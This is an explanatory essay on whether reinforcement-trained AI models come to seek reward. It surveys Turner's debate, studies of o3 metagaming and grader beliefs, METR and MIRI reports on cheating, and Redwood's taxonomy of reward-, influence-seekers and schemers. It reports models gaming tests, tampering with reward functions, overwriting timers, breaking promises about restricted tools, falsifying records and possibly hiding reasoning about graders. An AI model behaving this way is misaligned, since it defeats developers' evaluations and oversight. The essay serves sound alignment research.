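Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that a network that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the first approach. The two approaches differ wherever the grader makes predictable mistakes. Suppose the grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and this earns the network a point on the 2 per cent of all tasks where it would otherwise fail. Aiming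 for the grader's approval then earns an average of 0.02 more points per task.

Steve Byrnes, who also works on alignment, answered that reward and task completion may coincide in an agent's first examples, so the agent could come to favour either. An agent that already favours the task, and understands its own training, might then avoid situations that would change its aims. The outcome depends on the order in which a network learns things, so neither argument gives a general answer.

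Evan Hubinger and Richard Ngo thought the mistake Turner was correcting was rarer than he believed. Hubinger pointed out that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he had co-written three years earlier, stated explicitly that nobody knew how to train an agent to optimise a specified reward. Turner replied that he kept having to explain the point, including to a senior researcher who then acknowledged the mistake.

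### What Turner later changed

By 2025, language models were often cheating to get better scores, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He answered that the usual term, "reward hacking", covers two kinds of behaviour. In *reward optimisation*, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. In *specification gaming*, it produces a high-scoring output in an unintended way, for example by storing the expected answers to software tests instead of writing a working program.

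Turner thinks almost all the observed cheating is specification gaming, which his essay wasn't about. He cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers trained Claude on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. Given the chance to modify its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The result was good evidence about that model, but developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

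The line between the two behaviours isn't always clear. In one reported case, a model that had to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. One could call the timer part of the reward function or merely one of its inputs.

Turner withdrew one argument, that reward-seeking would have to become established early in reinforcement learning, before a network has learned what reward is. A language model has already learned about reward from its pre-training text.

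A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a network takes an action with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where

s = a × T + b × G

T is 1 when a trash detector is active, G is 1 when a feature for "a grader would approve of this" is active, and both are otherwise 0. If the action earns a reward of 1, REINFORCE changes the weights as follows:

- a rises by step size × (1 − p) × T
- b rises by step size × (1 − p) × G

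If the network has the grader feature, b rises together with a; otherwise, G is always 0 and b never changes. Suppose there are nine other tasks, each with its own detector, and G is active in all ten. If every weight starts at zero and the step size is 0.1, one rewarded attempt at each task raises b to about 0.45, while no task's own weight exceeds 0.05.

Turner mentioned in 2022 that a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in this way. But a feature for "this is what the user wants" would grow just as fast if it were active on the same attempts. The example therefore explains how reward-seeking could develop, but not why it would become stronger than other motivations.

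Turner also worries that pre-training text portrays clever AIs as obsessed with reward. A model that comes to regard itself as a clever AI might then play the part, much as the persona selection model would predict. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He has said he would be wrong if a published study found a system that met three conditions:

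1. Offered a clear choice, it prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and in varied situations.
2. This preference came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximise reward.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

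He adds that even such a result would not undermine his conceptual point that reward is not a goal by definition, since it would show only that reward had become that system's goal.

### Models that think about their graders

OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how a model's written reasoning changed during part of the reinforcement learning behind o3, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased in tests of engineering ability.

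Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also became more common in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it. But it still very rarely cheated successfully in the training tasks, so a model that thinks about reward isn't necessarily gaming it. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic doubts that the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

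What a model writes about graders might also have little effect on what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the effect directly by changing what models believed about their graders:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that the grader preferred one behaviour and another authority preferred the opposite.
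2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The two authorities need to be set against each other because, in early experiments with only one authority, models often inferred that the others would agree with it. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please the user.

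In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it then needed to complete the task. The documents described the grader as favouring honesty and OpenAI's leadership as favouring task completion, or the reverse. The table shows how often two versions of o3, saved early and late in the same training run, broke the promise.

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early version | Late version |
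|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader's style preferences also grew during training, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that another team had trained to cheat. Swapping the beliefs changed how often it used a certain coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 points for the original model.

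This is strong evidence that beliefs about a grader can affect a trained model's choices, and that this effect can grow during reinforcement learning. The behavior doesn't meet Turner's conditions, because the models did what they thought the grader liked without trying to alter the reward signal. The results come from versions of o3 without safety training, and mostly from coding tasks.

Activity inside other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently depending on how exploitable they are, and that this difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was contributing to its score.

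Cheating has continued in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

Telling a model not to cheat may have little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the AI-safety institute MIRI, describes a task on which a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the rate at 80 per cent, and when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95 per cent. The difference may be due to chance, but neither request came close to stopping the cheating. These results alone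 don't show what the model was aiming at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark's team, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. The model could do this out of habit, without any thought of reward.

### Seeking to survive training

Reward isn't the only simple goal that could help a network do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by an AI-safety organisation, proposes a wider family of motives that aim at whatever lets a pattern of behaviour persist through training and into use:

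- A *reward-seeker* tries to get a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share that reward.
- A *return-seeker* cares only about the rewards that follow its current action, which are what strengthen or weaken that action.
- An *influence-seeker* tries to remain the model that the developer puts to use, even if it has to give up reward.

If a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is usual for language models, the first two behave identically. Redwood Research argues that goals like these are plausible because each is simple and applies to every task. A *schemer* also behaves well in training, but does so to serve some long-term goal of its own. That takes an extra step of reasoning, which might fade if training never requires it.

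One way to look for reward-seekers is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model control over its own reward in a sealed environment. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept, even if accepting means the developers will never use it again. An influence-seeker would refuse, and so would a model that did what its developers wanted. If developers respond by training against acceptance, they may end up with an influence-seeker that is much harder to detect.

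These types are idealised, and Redwood Research expects real motives to be mixed. Its argument shows which motives training could favour, but isn't evidence that any existing model has them.

### The same behaviour from different motives

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score from the grader and a model that aims to do what its developers want behave identically, so testing under those conditions cannot distinguish them. A test can tell them apart by changing what they believe about the grader, because the two should then act differently from each other.

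Even that method can't determine why a model cares about the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Reading its reasoning may not help. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that speculated so much about what its evaluators wanted it to think that its reasoning could be interpreted in almost any way.

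Good behaviour after safety training is ambiguous too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late version of o3 from their training run with the version OpenAI released, using a test in which a model can falsify records to avoid a penalty. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and metagaming in the written reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the intended reasons or still reasoned about its graders without writing it down.
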